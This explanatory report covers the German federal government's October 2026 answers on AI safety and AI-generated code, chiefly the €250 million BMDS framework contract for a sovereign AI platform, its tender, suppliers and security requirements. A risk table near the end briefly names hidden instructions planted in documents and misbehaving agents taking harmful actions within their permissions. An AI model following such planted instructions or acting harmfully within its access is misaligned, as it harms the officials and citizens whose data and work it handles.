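# The German government's €250 million for secure AI and its decision on AI-generated code

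## What the government said in October 2026

On 27 October 2026, the press service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, published short notices on two of the federal government's answers to written questions about artificial intelligence, one on the safety of powerful AI models and the other on the use of AI to write software for federal bodies. In *Bundesregierung*, a short article for the German technology site mobiFlip, Hesse (2026) combined the two in one headline: 250 million euros for secure AI, but no labelling duty. Hesse uses "labelling duty", or "disclosure duty", to mean an obligation on suppliers to state which parts of the software they deliver are AI-generated.

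The government is buying a cloud platform on which its own offices can build and run AI applications, rather than funding research or work on making AI safe. Further down, Hesse describes the measure as "up to" €250 million for a framework contract on secure and sovereign AI platform services. In German IT policy, "sovereign" roughly means under the buyer's legal and technical control and not dependent on one foreign supplier, though definitions vary. The €250 million is a limit on orders, and it probably isn't new, since the government had signed a contract of almost exactly that size in May 2026.

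### The answer on AI safety

According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government sees a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI. It is building the ability to analyse and assess advanced models independently and pushing for common safety standards.

Hesse adds the threat that the government had in mind. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cybersecurity authority; it warns of threats and sets security requirements for federal IT. It expects AI to make cyberattacks more dangerous, because attackers will be able to exploit known flaws sooner after they become public and the people who run the affected systems will have less time to close them. In response, Hesse reports, the government is relying on these measures:

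- expanding the German AI Safety and Security Institute (German AISI), so that it can assess powerful AI independently;
- developing common safety standards and reliable test methods;
- up to €250 million for the framework contract on AI platform services;
- security checks and continuous monitoring of IT systems.

Only the platform has a stated price. It concerns where federal offices run their AI and who controls the machines, whereas an institute that tests models, or a standard for testing them, addresses what an AI system might do. A platform can matter a good deal for security. For example, an office that sends confidential files to a foreign chatbot has a problem that a German data centre would solve. But a platform doesn't establish whether the model itself is safe.

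The money for the platform also does not pay for the institute. The government decided on 8 June 2026 to set up the German AISI (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). On the same day as the two notices, the Bundestag's press service published another, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), on a government answer about the institute alone. In that answer, the government conceded that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and said it would build the institute up step by step. So in October the government intended to "expand" the institute but had no budget for doing so.

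The government also told its questioners that it has no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, according to Hesse. It pointed instead to its continuing observation of the field and to existing European rules.

### What "up to €250 million" commits the state to

In a framework contract, a public buyer and one or more suppliers agree in advance on the terms of orders that the buyer may place later. They settle what the suppliers offer, how prices work, which conditions apply and how long the arrangement lasts, but not how much the buyer will order. Each order is known as a call-off, and only call-offs cost the state money.

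The ceiling value is the most that the buyer may order in total. Companies deciding whether to bid need to know how large the business could become, and without a limit a buyer could avoid competition for years by extending a contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore held in 2021, in the Danish case *Simonsen & Weel*, that a buyer must announce a maximum quantity or value at the start, and that the framework agreement has no further effect once orders reach it.

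If a ministry orders €2 million worth of computing under a contract with a €250 million ceiling, the state owes €2 million, and federal bodies may still order up to €248 million more. If nobody does, the final bill for orders under the contract is €2 million. The ceiling is also a poor forecast of spending, because buyers have good reason to set it high. If orders reach the limit early, the buyer has to run a new tender.

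Hesse does not name the contract. The best match is a contract for a platform for AI applications, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *KI-Cloud und GovTech* based on European procurement notices. The government tendered it in October 2025 and signed it on 19 May 2026. It is worth up to €249.6 million before tax over up to four years. If federal bodies used the full amount over four years, they would order about €62 million of services a year.

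The identification is based on the sum and the subject, and the sums could match by coincidence. A second German public-sector contract also has a ceiling of €250 million, and Cornelißen wrote his article because it was causing confusion. It belongs to GovTech Platforms GmbH, a subsidiary of the association GovTech Deutschland, and covers a portal for ordering and paying for cloud resources. The portal is not an AI service, and the federal government is not the buyer, so "Secure and sovereign AI platform services" fits the federal contract much better. If the match is right, the government in October was listing something it had already bought the right to use, and the €250 million included no new money.

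The buyer in the federal contract is the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), led by Karsten Wildberger. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government created it in May 2025 out of units from other ministries and the Chancellery. BMDS has the unusual power to veto other ministries' IT spending, and it has used this veto across the board since work began on the 2027 federal budget, according to the Bundestag's *Arbeiten zur Gründung der IT-Einkauforganisationen laufen* (2026). The veto lets BMDS stop another ministry's project, but it doesn't let BMDS spend up to the ceiling of a framework contract if the Bundestag hasn't approved the money.

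### The answer on AI-generated code

BMDS also led on the answer about software. The government views AI in software development favourably and believes it can improve the quality of the work and speed it up. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung* (2026) expressly extends this view to software that federal bodies buy.

The journalist Stefan Krempl gives the fullest account in *Vibe-Coding im Amt* (2026). He reports that the questioners feared AI tools would introduce security flaws that nobody notices. The ministry replied that the quality of the finished software matters, whatever tool the programmer used. It pointed to the EVB-IT, the standard contract terms that German public bodies use to buy IT, and acknowledged that these currently contain no special duty to disclose AI-generated code. Suppliers therefore do not have to state whether they used an AI coding assistant (a tool that writes or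 changes code on instruction) or how much of the code it produced.

Both journalists report that the standard terms, the EVB-IT, contain no duty to disclose AI use at present ("derzeit"). The government did not tell its questioners that federal offices are barred from asking suppliers about AI, and buyers can add their own requirements to a standard contract. ITZBund, the federal government's central IT service provider, runs data centres and develops software for federal authorities. It already adds clauses for sensitive software development, though the reports do not link those clauses to disclosure. The standard terms matter because most buyers start from them. Without a disclosure duty in those terms, an office gets disclosure only if someone there thinks to ask and the supplier agrees.

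In its narrow sense, "vibe coding" means having AI write software from plain-language instructions, with little or no human review. Krempl uses the term more broadly, for working with an AI in natural language instead of writing code by hand. The government's praise makes sense for the broad meaning, since a programmer who uses an assistant and then checks its work may well be faster and no more careless than before. The praise would make much less sense for code that nobody has read. Krempl's account of the answer, which mentions scans, tests and regular code reviews at ITZBund, gives no sign that the government meant such code.

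### What a written inquiry can and cannot do

Both answers respond to written inquiries (Kleine Anfragen), a routine form of parliamentary business. A parliamentary group, or at least five percent of the Bundestag's members, can submit a set of questions to the federal government. The government must answer in writing, normally within two weeks, though it can ask for more time. The Bundestag publishes the questions and answers as numbered printed papers (Drucksachen). In the number 21/8324, 21 stands for the electoral term.

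An exchange from the summer of 2026 shows the form. In June, *Die Zeit* reported that at least one of Wildberger's speeches was written entirely by AI. Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026), members of the Left party's group, followed up on the report in *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (printed paper 21/7187, 17 July) and asked how the government used generative AI. They gave their reasons in a preamble, then put their questions under the customary formula "Wir fragen die Bundesregierung" (we ask the federal government). The federal government answered two weeks later, in printed paper 21/7443 of 31 July (Bundesregierung, 2026). As is usual, one ministry, in this case BMDS, took the lead and replied in the name of the whole government after consulting the others.

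The October questions on software came from the AfD, a far-right party and the largest opposition group in the Bundestag. In printed paper 21/8324, the party asked about security risks from AI in programming for the federal administration and about quality checks, according to the Bundestag's *AfD erkundigt sich nach Vibe Coding* (2026), dated 12 October. The answer on AI safety probably responds to the AfD's next-numbered inquiry, 21/8325, which the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) summarised on 20 October. This is an inference from the matching subjects and dates. In that inquiry, the AfD asked about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can quickly find weaknesses in existing code. Hesse's article on the answers says the BSI is in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but has not tested it.

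This account of the two answers is based on the Bundestag's notices and on the articles by Hesse and Krempl, not on the printed papers. The part about the €250 million is based on Hesse alone. His wording is specific enough to establish what kind of sum it is, and Cornelißen's procurement data independently support that reading. But the government's exact wording could still differ in ways that matter, such as whether it presented the contract as new.

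The Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that the constitution gives members of parliament the right to question the government, including by written inquiry, and obliges the government to answer. Ministers may withhold information only on particular grounds, such as state security or the confidentiality of their own deliberations. Journalists and opposition members can therefore treat an answer as the government's official position and hold ministers to it later.

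But the government's answers depend on the questions, so written inquiries work best when the questioner already has a fair idea of what to ask. In November 2026 the government answered an inquiry from the Greens about GovTech Deutschland and, as Cornelißen notes, mentioned neither of the two €250 million contracts. The answer gave a lot of information about the association but none about its largest cloud contract.

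The government cannot make law or grant itself money by answering a question. The Bundestag does not vote on the answer and normally does not debate it. To spend money on the AI platform, federal bodies have to place call-offs and pay for them from budgets that the Bundestag has passed. A general disclosure duty for AI-generated code would need new wording in the EVB-IT, or a statute. The October answers provided neither, so suppliers had the same obligations on 28 October as on 26 October.

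## October 2025 to autumn 2026: the €250 million contract

On 20 October 2025, BMDS (2025) published a call for bids titled "BMDS-KI-Plattform" in Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the EU's online journal for public contracts. It wanted a framework contract with two companies for "platform as a service" (PaaS) for AI applications. With PaaS, the supplier provides and maintains everything beneath the customer's own applications, from the computers to the development tools. Seven months later, after a dispute over a losing bid that involved Google, BMDS had its two suppliers.

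### What BMDS put out to tender

BMDS asked for a platform that works across different clouds. It had to run applications in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, so that offices could move applications from one cloud to another. It had to offer GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and tools for deploying, updating and monitoring AI models. Offices had to be able to connect the systems they already run in their own data centres. The specification also required encryption, access control and logging.

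The first two applications due to move onto the platform were KIPITZ, an AI assistant that public employees use to search, summarise and translate documents, and an application meant to speed up planning and permit procedures. BMDS kept the option of adding more during the contract. These are ordinary office uses of AI, and the suppliers are responsible for keeping them running reliably and the data confidential.

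Bodies outside the federal government can also order under the contract. BMDS places orders for itself and for every part of the federal administration, including ITZBund. Govdigital, a cooperative of public IT providers, can order for itself and its members, many of which work for states and municipalities. Each order binds only the body it is for, so if the full €250 million were spent, some of it could come from state or municipal budgets.

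BMDS estimated that orders would total €208 million before tax over four years and set the ceiling 20 percent higher, at €249.6 million. The €250 million reported in October is therefore the estimate plus a safety margin. At Germany's standard VAT rate of 19 percent, orders up to the ceiling would cost about €297 million.

BMDS also told bidders, rather confusingly, that €200 million was secured, but that for €195 million of that sum it had a "begründete Erwartung", a reasonable expectation, that the funding could be secured. Funding for another €49.5 million was still uncertain. Taken literally, this means that only €5 million was firmly in place when BMDS asked for bids on a contract worth up to €250 million. The Bundestag approves spending a year at a time and had not yet passed even the 2026 budget, which makes this less alarming.

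The suppliers bear the risk of low demand. BMDS stated that no supplier would be entitled to orders of any particular size, that it was publishing the sums only for transparency under procurement law, and that bidders should take this into account in their prices. The contract runs for one year, and BMDS can extend it up to three times, by a year each time. The suppliers cannot insist on an extension.

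### How BMDS chose the suppliers

BMDS used a negotiated procedure with a prior call for competition. In this procedure, companies first apply to take part and show that they can do the work. The buyer then invites a limited number to make offers and can negotiate before deciding. BMDS planned to invite four to seven companies and reserved the right to accept an initial offer without negotiating.

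The entry requirements favoured established cloud companies. An applicant needed:

- average revenue of at least €10 million a year from PaaS over its last three financial years;
- three reference projects since 2022, each a container platform with more than 2,000 people using it at the same time;
- GPU or similar AI computing clusters, and data centres in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, with at least two separate sites;
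- certified systems for information security and quality management, and qualified technical staff.

Applicants who met the minimum could earn extra points for things such as earlier work for public bodies, using open standards almost throughout, and having moved a customer from one cloud provider to another. BMDS seems to have been worried about getting stuck with one supplier. The notice also advertised the tender as particularly suitable for start-ups, despite the revenue requirement. A young company could use a larger company's resources to meet that requirement, or join a larger company's bid.

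Eleven companies or groups applied and six made offers, according to the TED data that Cornelißen analysed. For the final decision, BMDS weighted the criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Price | 30% |
| Performance | 20% |
| Security | 20% |
| Sovereignty | 20% |
| Technical plan for putting the platform into operation | 10% |

Security and sovereignty together counted for more than price. A bidder that lost half the points for sovereignty, perhaps because a foreign company controlled part of its technology, would fall 10 points behind out of 100. It could make that up on price alone, but only with a discount large enough to put it ahead by a third of all the points available for price.

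The notice allowed American companies to compete. BMDS reserved the right to exclude bidders from countries that have no agreement with the EU on mutual access to public contracts. The United States has one, the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, and BMDS confirmed that it covered the tender. Google competed together with adesso, a German IT services company.

### The complaints and the award

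Before a German public buyer signs a contract of this size, it has to tell the losing bidders who won and why they lost, and then wait at least ten days. During that time a losing bidder can object to the buyer and, if that doesn't help, apply to a procurement tribunal, which for federal contracts is the Vergabekammer des Bundes in Bonn. Once the tribunal has informed the buyer of an application, the buyer may not sign until the tribunal has ruled and the time for an appeal has passed. So even an unsuccessful application can delay a contract for weeks or months.

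The trade journalist Alec Chizhik reports in *Germany Stack* (2026) that a consortium of Google and adesso went to the tribunal in May 2026 and later withdrew. He describes a single complaint, while T-Systems refers to several. Neither account gives the grounds. The withdrawal let BMDS sign the contract, but it also meant there was no ruling on whether BMDS had applied its criteria correctly, including the 20 percent for sovereignty.

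The best date for the contract is 19 May 2026, which Cornelißen takes from the official procurement data. Chizhik gives 21 May, the day his article appeared, and the winning companies announced their success on 20 and 22 May. If BMDS signed on 19 May, the tribunal proceedings must have ended by then, so the dispute probably lasted no more than a few weeks.

BMDS's contract partners are T-Systems International, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, and SVA System Vertrieb Alexander, a German IT company. Both brought partners. In T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026), the company presents the award as a joint win with the software group SAP and says that their bid ranked first. According to STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026), three companies share the work in the other group:

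- SVA is responsible for the overall architecture, for integrating the systems and for governance;
- Codesphere, a software company from Karlsruhe, supplies the platform layer on which applications run;
- STACKIT, the cloud business of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, supplies the data centres and computing.

The information about these partnerships comes from the companies themselves. Cornelißen points out that the official data list only T-Systems and SVA and describe subcontractors as "not yet known". That is no reason to doubt the announcements, but it means that BMDS has a contract with SVA, not with STACKIT, and would normally have to turn to SVA if STACKIT's servers failed.

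Chizhik reports that the group around T-Systems gets roughly 70 percent and the group around SVA the remaining 30 percent. If orders reach the ceiling, that would be about €175 million and €75 million. EU law requires a buyer with two suppliers and no new competition for each order to settle in advance how it will choose between them, so a fixed split makes sense. The percentages apply to what the public bodies actually order, which may be less than the ceiling or nothing at all. STACKIT described the project as worth approximately €250 million, but that is the ceiling for both groups together. If Chizhik's percentages are right, STACKIT's own group can expect at most about €75 million.

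With two suppliers, the government has the added work of keeping two platforms compatible, but it can move an application if one supplier performs badly or raises its prices, provided the application is portable. BMDS had asked for open interfaces and arrangements for leaving a supplier, but only an actual move would show whether a federal office could switch.

Chizhik describes the platform as part of the "Deutschland-Stack", a planned common technical foundation for the federal government, the states and the municipalities. Public bodies would share software and interfaces instead of each buying their own. This explains why govdigital can order under a federal contract, and why the companies spoke of a platform for all levels of government even though a single federal ministry ran the tender.

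### Three contracts with nearly the same ceiling

Hesse describes the contract in the October answer as one for "sichere und souveräne KI-Plattformdienste" (secure and sovereign AI platform services). The sum is not enough to identify it, because at least three German public-sector framework contracts from 2025 and 2026 have some connection with AI and ceilings that round to €250 million.

| | BMDS AI platform | GovTech multi-cloud broker | ITZBund AI services |
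|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | BMDS | GovTech Platforms GmbH | ITZBund |
| Subject | Platform for running AI applications | Portal for ordering and paying for cloud services | Services related to AI, in two lots |
| Ceiling | €249.6 million | €250 million | €249.665 million |
| Known winners | T-Systems, SVA | Bechtle | SVA (Lot 1) |

The GovTech contract is the easier one to confuse with the BMDS platform, for reasons beyond the sum. Bechtle, a German IT company, won it and signed on 29 April 2026, three weeks before BMDS signed its own. Bechtle announced it as a framework agreement for "cloud and AI services" and promised a "secure and sovereign" environment, repeating three of the key words in the October answer. All full members of GovTech Deutschland can order under it. BMDS has been a full member since January 2026, and its state secretary, Markus Richter, chairs the association's presidium,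 according to Cornelißen. The government says that federal employees have no part in GovTech Platforms' contract awards. Even so, a ministry could plausibly count Bechtle's contract among the federal government's measures.

The subject of the contract makes this unlikely, though. Bechtle brokers services from several cloud providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the European providers Exoscale, STACKIT and Telekom's T Cloud Public. The original tender, GovTech Platforms' *Multicloud-Broker* (2025), did not mention AI. It also gave price a 50 percent weight, compared with 30 percent at BMDS, and listed no separate criterion for sovereignty. An office can buy AI services through Bechtle's portal, but "AI platform services" would be a strange name for the portal itself.

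Some companies are involved in both, which adds to the confusion. STACKIT and Telekom sell through Bechtle's portal and also supply the BMDS platform. Codesphere holds a separate GovTech contract for software that runs applications across several clouds, with a ceiling that rose from €25 million to €30.78 million between two official notices. Cornelißen examined these overlaps and concluded that they are not evidence of a link between the awards. That seems right, since a limited number of companies can run a German public-sector cloud, and they are likely to bid for most of the large contracts.

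ITZBund's contract is closest to the BMDS platform in value. The tender database BidsFactory, which copies official notices, lists two lots with ceilings of €116.3 million and €133.365 million (*Framework agreement for IT services*, 2025). Together they exceed the BMDS ceiling by €65,000. ITZBund is a federal body, so the government could easily have listed this contract too. But its German title refers to "Dienstleistung für KI" (services for AI) and doesn't mention a platform or sovereignty.

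The BMDS title, by contrast, matches the October wording almost term by term. BMDS asked for "PaaS-Dienste" (platform services) for AI applications on a cloud platform that is "sicher" (secure) and "souverän" (sovereign), and the government's phrase looks like a shortened version of this. BMDS is also the buyer, and the amount in the notice rounds to "up to €250 million". The BMDS contract is therefore very probably the one in the October answer. The printed answer could confirm this if it includes the contract's name or reference number, O042-25-001.

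Adding the three ceilings together, for a total of about €749 million, would be a mistake. An office might meet the same need under any of the three contracts, and money it spends under one is no longer available for the others.

### From the ceiling to the bill

If, for example, public bodies placed orders worth €40 million before tax in the first year of the BMDS contract, by May 2027, €209.6 million would remain available, neither spent nor owed. If Chizhik's split applies, about €28 million of the orders would go to T-Systems and €12 million to SVA.

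If BMDS lets the contract end after the first year, the unused €210 million lapses, and neither supplier can claim compensation for orders that were never placed. If BMDS extends the contract for all three further years, orders would have to average almost €70 million a year to reach the ceiling, or €56 million a year to reach the ministry's own estimate of €208 million. A slow start would make the €250 million figure less realistic with each year of low orders, because more would have to be ordered in the remaining years.

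Orders and payments can also fall in different years. If an office orders €10 million worth of computing for two years, the whole €10 million counts against the ceiling at once, but the office may pay half in each year. The platform's cost so far is therefore the total of payments, since the value of orders includes money the state has committed but not yet paid.

The public figures are only for the whole contract, which STACKIT, Chizhik and Hesse each put at about €250 million. The earliest orders would presumably pay for running KIPITZ and the planning application, since BMDS named these in the tender and Chizhik expected KIPITZ to be the first live use in 2026. The €40 million that BidsFactory reports for SVA's award is for Lot 1 of the separate ITZBund contract, not a first order for the BMDS platform. That lot has a ceiling of €116.3 million, which shows how far a ceiling can exceed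 the value a buyer reports at the award.

Some coverage in May had already described the ceiling as spending. The trade publication Converge Digest wrote that the ministry was "booking €250 million in domestic AI data center capacity", and Chizhik wrote of around €250 million "flowing into" a sovereign AI cloud. A booking would oblige the state to pay for reserved capacity. BMDS had ruled this out in the tender by denying suppliers any right to orders.

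Converge Digest also reports that Telekom's part of the platform will draw on more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in an underground data centre in Munich. This indicates how much computing Telekom could offer, but it is a poor guide to how much the government will use, since a federal office might need only a few GPUs for a document assistant. According to the same article, public authorities can also order T Cloud Public through a separate framework agreement for cloud and AI services, apparently the one with Bechtle.

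### Other federal money for AI

Vaguer reports of larger plans followed in the autumn. On 15 October 2026, twelve days before the Bundestag's notices, the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney published a one-sentence item saying that the German government reportedly planned to invest several hundred million euros in AI projects. The item, 东方财富网's *德国政府据悉计划向AI项目投资数亿欧元* (2026), credits the Chinese news agency Cailianshe and gives no ministry, programme or period. The amount could include the platform contract or be entirely separate from it. The item is almost worthless as evidence of new spending, and it doesn't justify adding "several hundred million" to the €250 million.

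More is known about a national AI plan that Politico described in early November from a government document. The Russian business news agency Prime summarised the report in ПРАЙМ's *В Германии разработали амбициозный план по развитию ИИ, пишет Politico* (2026). Prime belongs to a Russian state media group, and its summary is second-hand, so the details deserve some caution. By its account, the government wants Germany to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to narrow the gap with the United States and China. The plan sets these targets for 2030:

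- computing capacity for AI in German data centres rises by 300 percent from its 2025 level, which means that it quadruples;
- at least 80 percent of large companies use AI;
- 90 percent of federal authorities have at least one AI application.

The plan did not identify a source of funding. According to ПРАЙМ, the document stated that its measures were not yet approved budget decisions and did not determine future spending. The government had taken the same position in the tender a year earlier, when BMDS named a large sum but denied any obligation to spend it. Unlike the plan, the platform contract fixes suppliers and terms, so an office with money can place an order.

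The target for federal authorities is little help in predicting how much of the €250 million they will use. It could bring the platform a good deal of business. If almost every authority needs an AI application by 2030, many will look for somewhere to run it, and the BMDS contract can last until about May 2030 if BMDS uses all its options. But an authority could meet the target with one small application that costs very little. It could also use a commercial AI service through Bechtle's portal, or a system in its own data centre.

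Another AI project involving SAP collapsed in the autumn and could easily be mistaken for the platform contract. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reported in October 2026 that Germany was pulling out of a project with SAP and the French AI company Mistral, and that a framework contract was off the table. On 3 December the government said that it had never had a binding framework agreement with the two companies. It had signed a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore closer cooperation, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026). Such a letter creates no right to order anything and sets no prices. SAP's role in the BMDS platform comes from its partnership with T-Systems in a separate tender, and the end of the Mistral project does not affect it.

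The 2027 budget matters more for the platform than any of these plans. If the contract runs from the date of signature, its first year ends in May 2027, so that budget has to cover the last months of the first year and the first months of any extension. German budget law also requires a ministry to obtain a commitment authorisation (Verpflichtungsermächtigung) from the Bundestag before committing money from later years. BMDS could therefore have the contractual right to extend the platform for another year but lack the authority to place a large order.

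A single budget line may not show the full cost. BMDS places the orders for federal offices, but each order binds the office that receives the service, so other ministries and their agencies may pay some of the bills from their own budgets. Orders through govdigital would appear in state or municipal accounts. To find out how much public bodies had spent on the platform, a member of the Bundestag would have to ask for the value of all orders and payments to date, broken down by the body that paid.

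## What "secure and sovereign" requires of the platform

BMDS described the platform it wanted to buy as "secure" and "sovereign". In practice, these words stand for requirements on data centres, encryption, audits and interfaces. Most of the requirements concern who can access the data, whether the service keeps running and how easily an office can leave a supplier. They have little to do with whether an AI model gives correct answers.

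### Minimum conditions and extra points

Among the security and sovereignty features that BMDS listed for applicants, some were compulsory and others only earned points.

| Subject | Condition for taking part | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO 9001 (quality), or equivalent proof | C5 report, or a C5 audit under way |
| Outages | Two sites at least 5 km apart, with separate power and cooling | Three sites, two of them at least 200 km apart |
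| Encryption | Encryption of stored and transmitted data | Encryption under the customer's control |
| Access | Multi-factor login for administrators, rules on roles and rights | "Zero trust", rights limited to what a user's task requires |
| Changing supplier | Earlier projects with open interfaces and open-source technology | Earlier projects with exit strategies or a move between providers |

"Zero trust" means that the system checks every request for access, even one from inside the network.

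These conditions applied to the companies. For the details of the platform itself, BMDS referred bidders to the specification and the draft contract.

Some press coverage describes stricter requirements than the notice does. Massow (2026), in *Germany's Stack Goes Live*, calls zero trust and customer-supplied encryption keys mandatory. In the notice, zero trust earned an applicant one point out of seven for technical equipment, and customer-supplied keys appear only as an example of how the platform might handle encryption. The specification may have been stricter, but the notice alone doesn't support Massow's description.

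### C5 and IT-Grundschutz

C5, short for Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, is BSI's list of security criteria for cloud services. It covers subjects such as staff, buildings, encryption, security incidents and moving data to another provider. A cloud provider describes its service and safeguards, then hires an independent auditor, rather than BSI, to check them against the criteria.

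The auditor can write two types of report. For Type 1, the auditor judges whether the safeguards are suitable and in place on a particular date. For Type 2, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose a provider promises to cancel administrators' access within a day of their leaving. For Type 1, the auditor checks that the provider has a suitable procedure. For Type 2, the auditor also picks some former administrators and looks up when they lost access. The report lists any failures, so a customer needs to read it rather than just ask whether it exists.

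C5 also requires providers to disclose where they process data and which country's courts have jurisdiction, and to examine official requests for data before complying. It does not require them to be European, and the large American cloud companies have C5 reports. A C5 report is therefore good evidence of security but weak evidence of sovereignty.

IT-Grundschutz, BSI's baseline protection method, covers an organisation's whole IT environment, including its staff and premises. An organisation using it goes through these steps:

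1. It lists its applications, computers, networks and rooms.
2. For each, it estimates the harm if someone read the data, altered it or made it unavailable.
3. It selects the matching modules from BSI's compendium, which prescribe safeguards.
4. It compares those safeguards with the ones it has and closes the gaps.
5. Where the possible harm is high, it analyses the remaining risks separately.

A BSI-licensed auditor can then examine the result, and BSI issues the certificate. This is a form of ISO 27001 certificate, but an ordinary one leaves an organisation more freedom to choose its own safeguards. BMDS accepted an ordinary certificate, and its notice does not mention IT-Grundschutz.

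STACKIT, one of the suppliers, describes itself as a "BSI-certified cloud provider" but doesn't name the certificate, so the claim is hard to interpret. A C5 report would not fit the description, because it comes from an auditor and not from BSI.

Other German buyers have been more explicit. GovTech Platforms named C5 and IT-Grundschutz as reference standards in its tender *Secure Multi-Cloud Application Orchestration Plane* (2026). Although the notice for the federal platform contains little about the two standards, they will still apply. Federal ministries must apply IT-Grundschutz to their own IT, and BSI's minimum standard for external cloud services builds on C5.

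### Which documents may go onto the platform

The notice requires the suppliers' data centres to be in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, but not specifically in Germany. Telekom's T Cloud Public service goes further by processing data only in German data centres, according to Langkamp in *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*.

BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, its guidelines on AI for federal staff, currently allow staff to enter only public data into AI systems on external infrastructure. That rules out most case files, which contain personal details, business secrets or notes on internal decisions. Staff may enter sensitive data into systems on the administration's own infrastructure, or in a comparably secured cloud, if the responsible authority has approved the system for such data.

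A system must be expressly released before it can handle classified documents. The lowest of Germany's four classification levels, VS-NfD ("for official use only"), covers much routine but confidential government paperwork. The notice doesn't mention VS-NfD. BMDS notes in the guidelines that BSI may in future be able to release privately run systems, including clouds, for classified material.

Telekom and STACKIT are private companies, so the authorities could treat their platforms as external. Federal staff could then use them only for public documents, however many certificates the companies hold. The platforms would become useful for ordinary casework if the authorities accepted them as comparably secured clouds and approved them for use. That decision probably affects the contract's value more than any single technical requirement.

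### The layers and who supplies them

An AI assistant on the new platform depends on several layers of technology, and different companies supply them.

| Layer | What it does | T-Systems group | SVA group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Houses the computers, including the GPUs | Telekom | STACKIT |
| Cloud | Allocates computing power and storage | Telekom | STACKIT |
| Development platform | Runs applications and provides tools for building them | SAP | Codesphere |
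| Models | Generate the text | Not announced | Not announced |
| Applications | Give staff a screen to work with | KIPITZ, from ITZBund | KIPITZ, from ITZBund |

SAP contributes what T-Systems calls the SAP Business AI Platform. Both groups name KIPITZ as a use of their platform, but neither says how they will divide it between them.

The requirement for open interfaces mainly affects the middle of this table. Containers make an application easy to move only if it relies on functions that both clouds offer. If a programmer uses a function that only SAP provides, someone must rewrite that part before the application can run on Codesphere's platform. BMDS can require open interfaces from its suppliers, but each office also has to avoid convenient proprietary functions when it builds an application.

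KIPITZ existed before the contract. FragDenStaat (2024), a German transparency site, published an internal government paper describing a plan to start it in a public cloud. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026), a comparison of seven AI systems in German public administration, reports that by October 2025 ITZBund was running KIPITZ on its own servers with about 50 models available. Federal authorities paid for the GPUs they needed, and ITZBund operated them. Authorities could also connect outside models for non-critical work. The Finance Ministry's instance of KIPITZ was approved for VS-NfD material, and none of the other six systems had that approval.

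heise online's *Invisible Revolution* reports that ITZBund wrote the software itself and keeps the source code closed, although the models are open-source. The state therefore controls the application, but other authorities cannot simply copy and adapt it.

### One document on its way through KIPITZ

Suppose an official in a planning authority has a 60-page file of residents' objections to a new railway line and wants to know which ones concern noise. KIPITZ can search documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model along with the question. On the new platform, the file would typically take this route:

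1. **Application.** The official logs in, and KIPITZ checks which authority she belongs to and which data she may use. The file contains names and addresses, so she may upload it only if her authority has released the system for such data.
2. **Document service.** KIPITZ extracts the text, cuts it into passages and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It stores these in a database. When the official types her question, KIPITZ converts that too and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers.
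3. **Development platform.** SAP's or Codesphere's software keeps the KIPITZ containers running, passes the request on to a model and records it in a log.
4. **Model.** The model receives the question and perhaps ten passages. It generates an answer piece by piece, each time calculating which piece of text is likely to come next.
5. **Cloud and data centre.** Telekom's or STACKIT's machines do the calculation and store the file in encrypted form.

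The answer then returns to the official's screen, ideally with references to the pages it draws on. She has to check it, because the BMDS guidelines make staff as responsible for work they produce with AI as for any other work.

Encryption protects files in storage and on the network, but an ordinary language model can't work on encrypted text, so the text must be readable in the machine's memory while the model processes it. Control over the encryption keys therefore gives an authority only limited protection. With "bring your own key", the authority supplies the key, but the provider's systems use it. With "hold your own key", the authority keeps the key outside the provider's cloud and can refuse to unlock the data. But once the authority unlocks a document for the model, someone with full control of the machine could in principle read it.

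Massow writes that the platform's operator gets no access to readable data, but customer-supplied keys alone cannot guarantee that. "Confidential computing" would reduce the problem by running the calculation in a protected area of the hardware, shielded even from the operator. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia uses this technique in its AI system, according to Tiemann and Wachsmann. The federal government doesn't ask for it in its notice.

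### Secure infrastructure and safe model behaviour

The requirements deal with some risks of AI much better than others. Even if every layer worked as BMDS specified, the official could still get a bad summary.

| Risk | Relevant requirements in the notice | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Encryption, access rules, logging | Readable text during processing, mistakes by staff |
| Outages | Two sites, emergency and recovery plan | Events that hit both sites at once |
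| Foreign legal access | Data centres in the EU or EEA, possibly customer-held keys | Foreign legal claims on the operator |
| Wrong answers | A point for earlier projects with explainable AI | Most of the risk |
| Hidden instructions in documents | None specific | Most of the risk |
| Misbehaving agents | Access rules, logging | Harmful actions within an agent's permissions |
| Flawed generated code | None specific | Most of the risk |

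Storing data in Europe doesn't by itself protect it from foreign legal access. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. That includes data an American company holds in a Frankfurt data centre. Using a German operator reduces the risk considerably, but perhaps not to zero, since Telekom and the Schwarz Group both have large businesses in the United States that American courts can reach.

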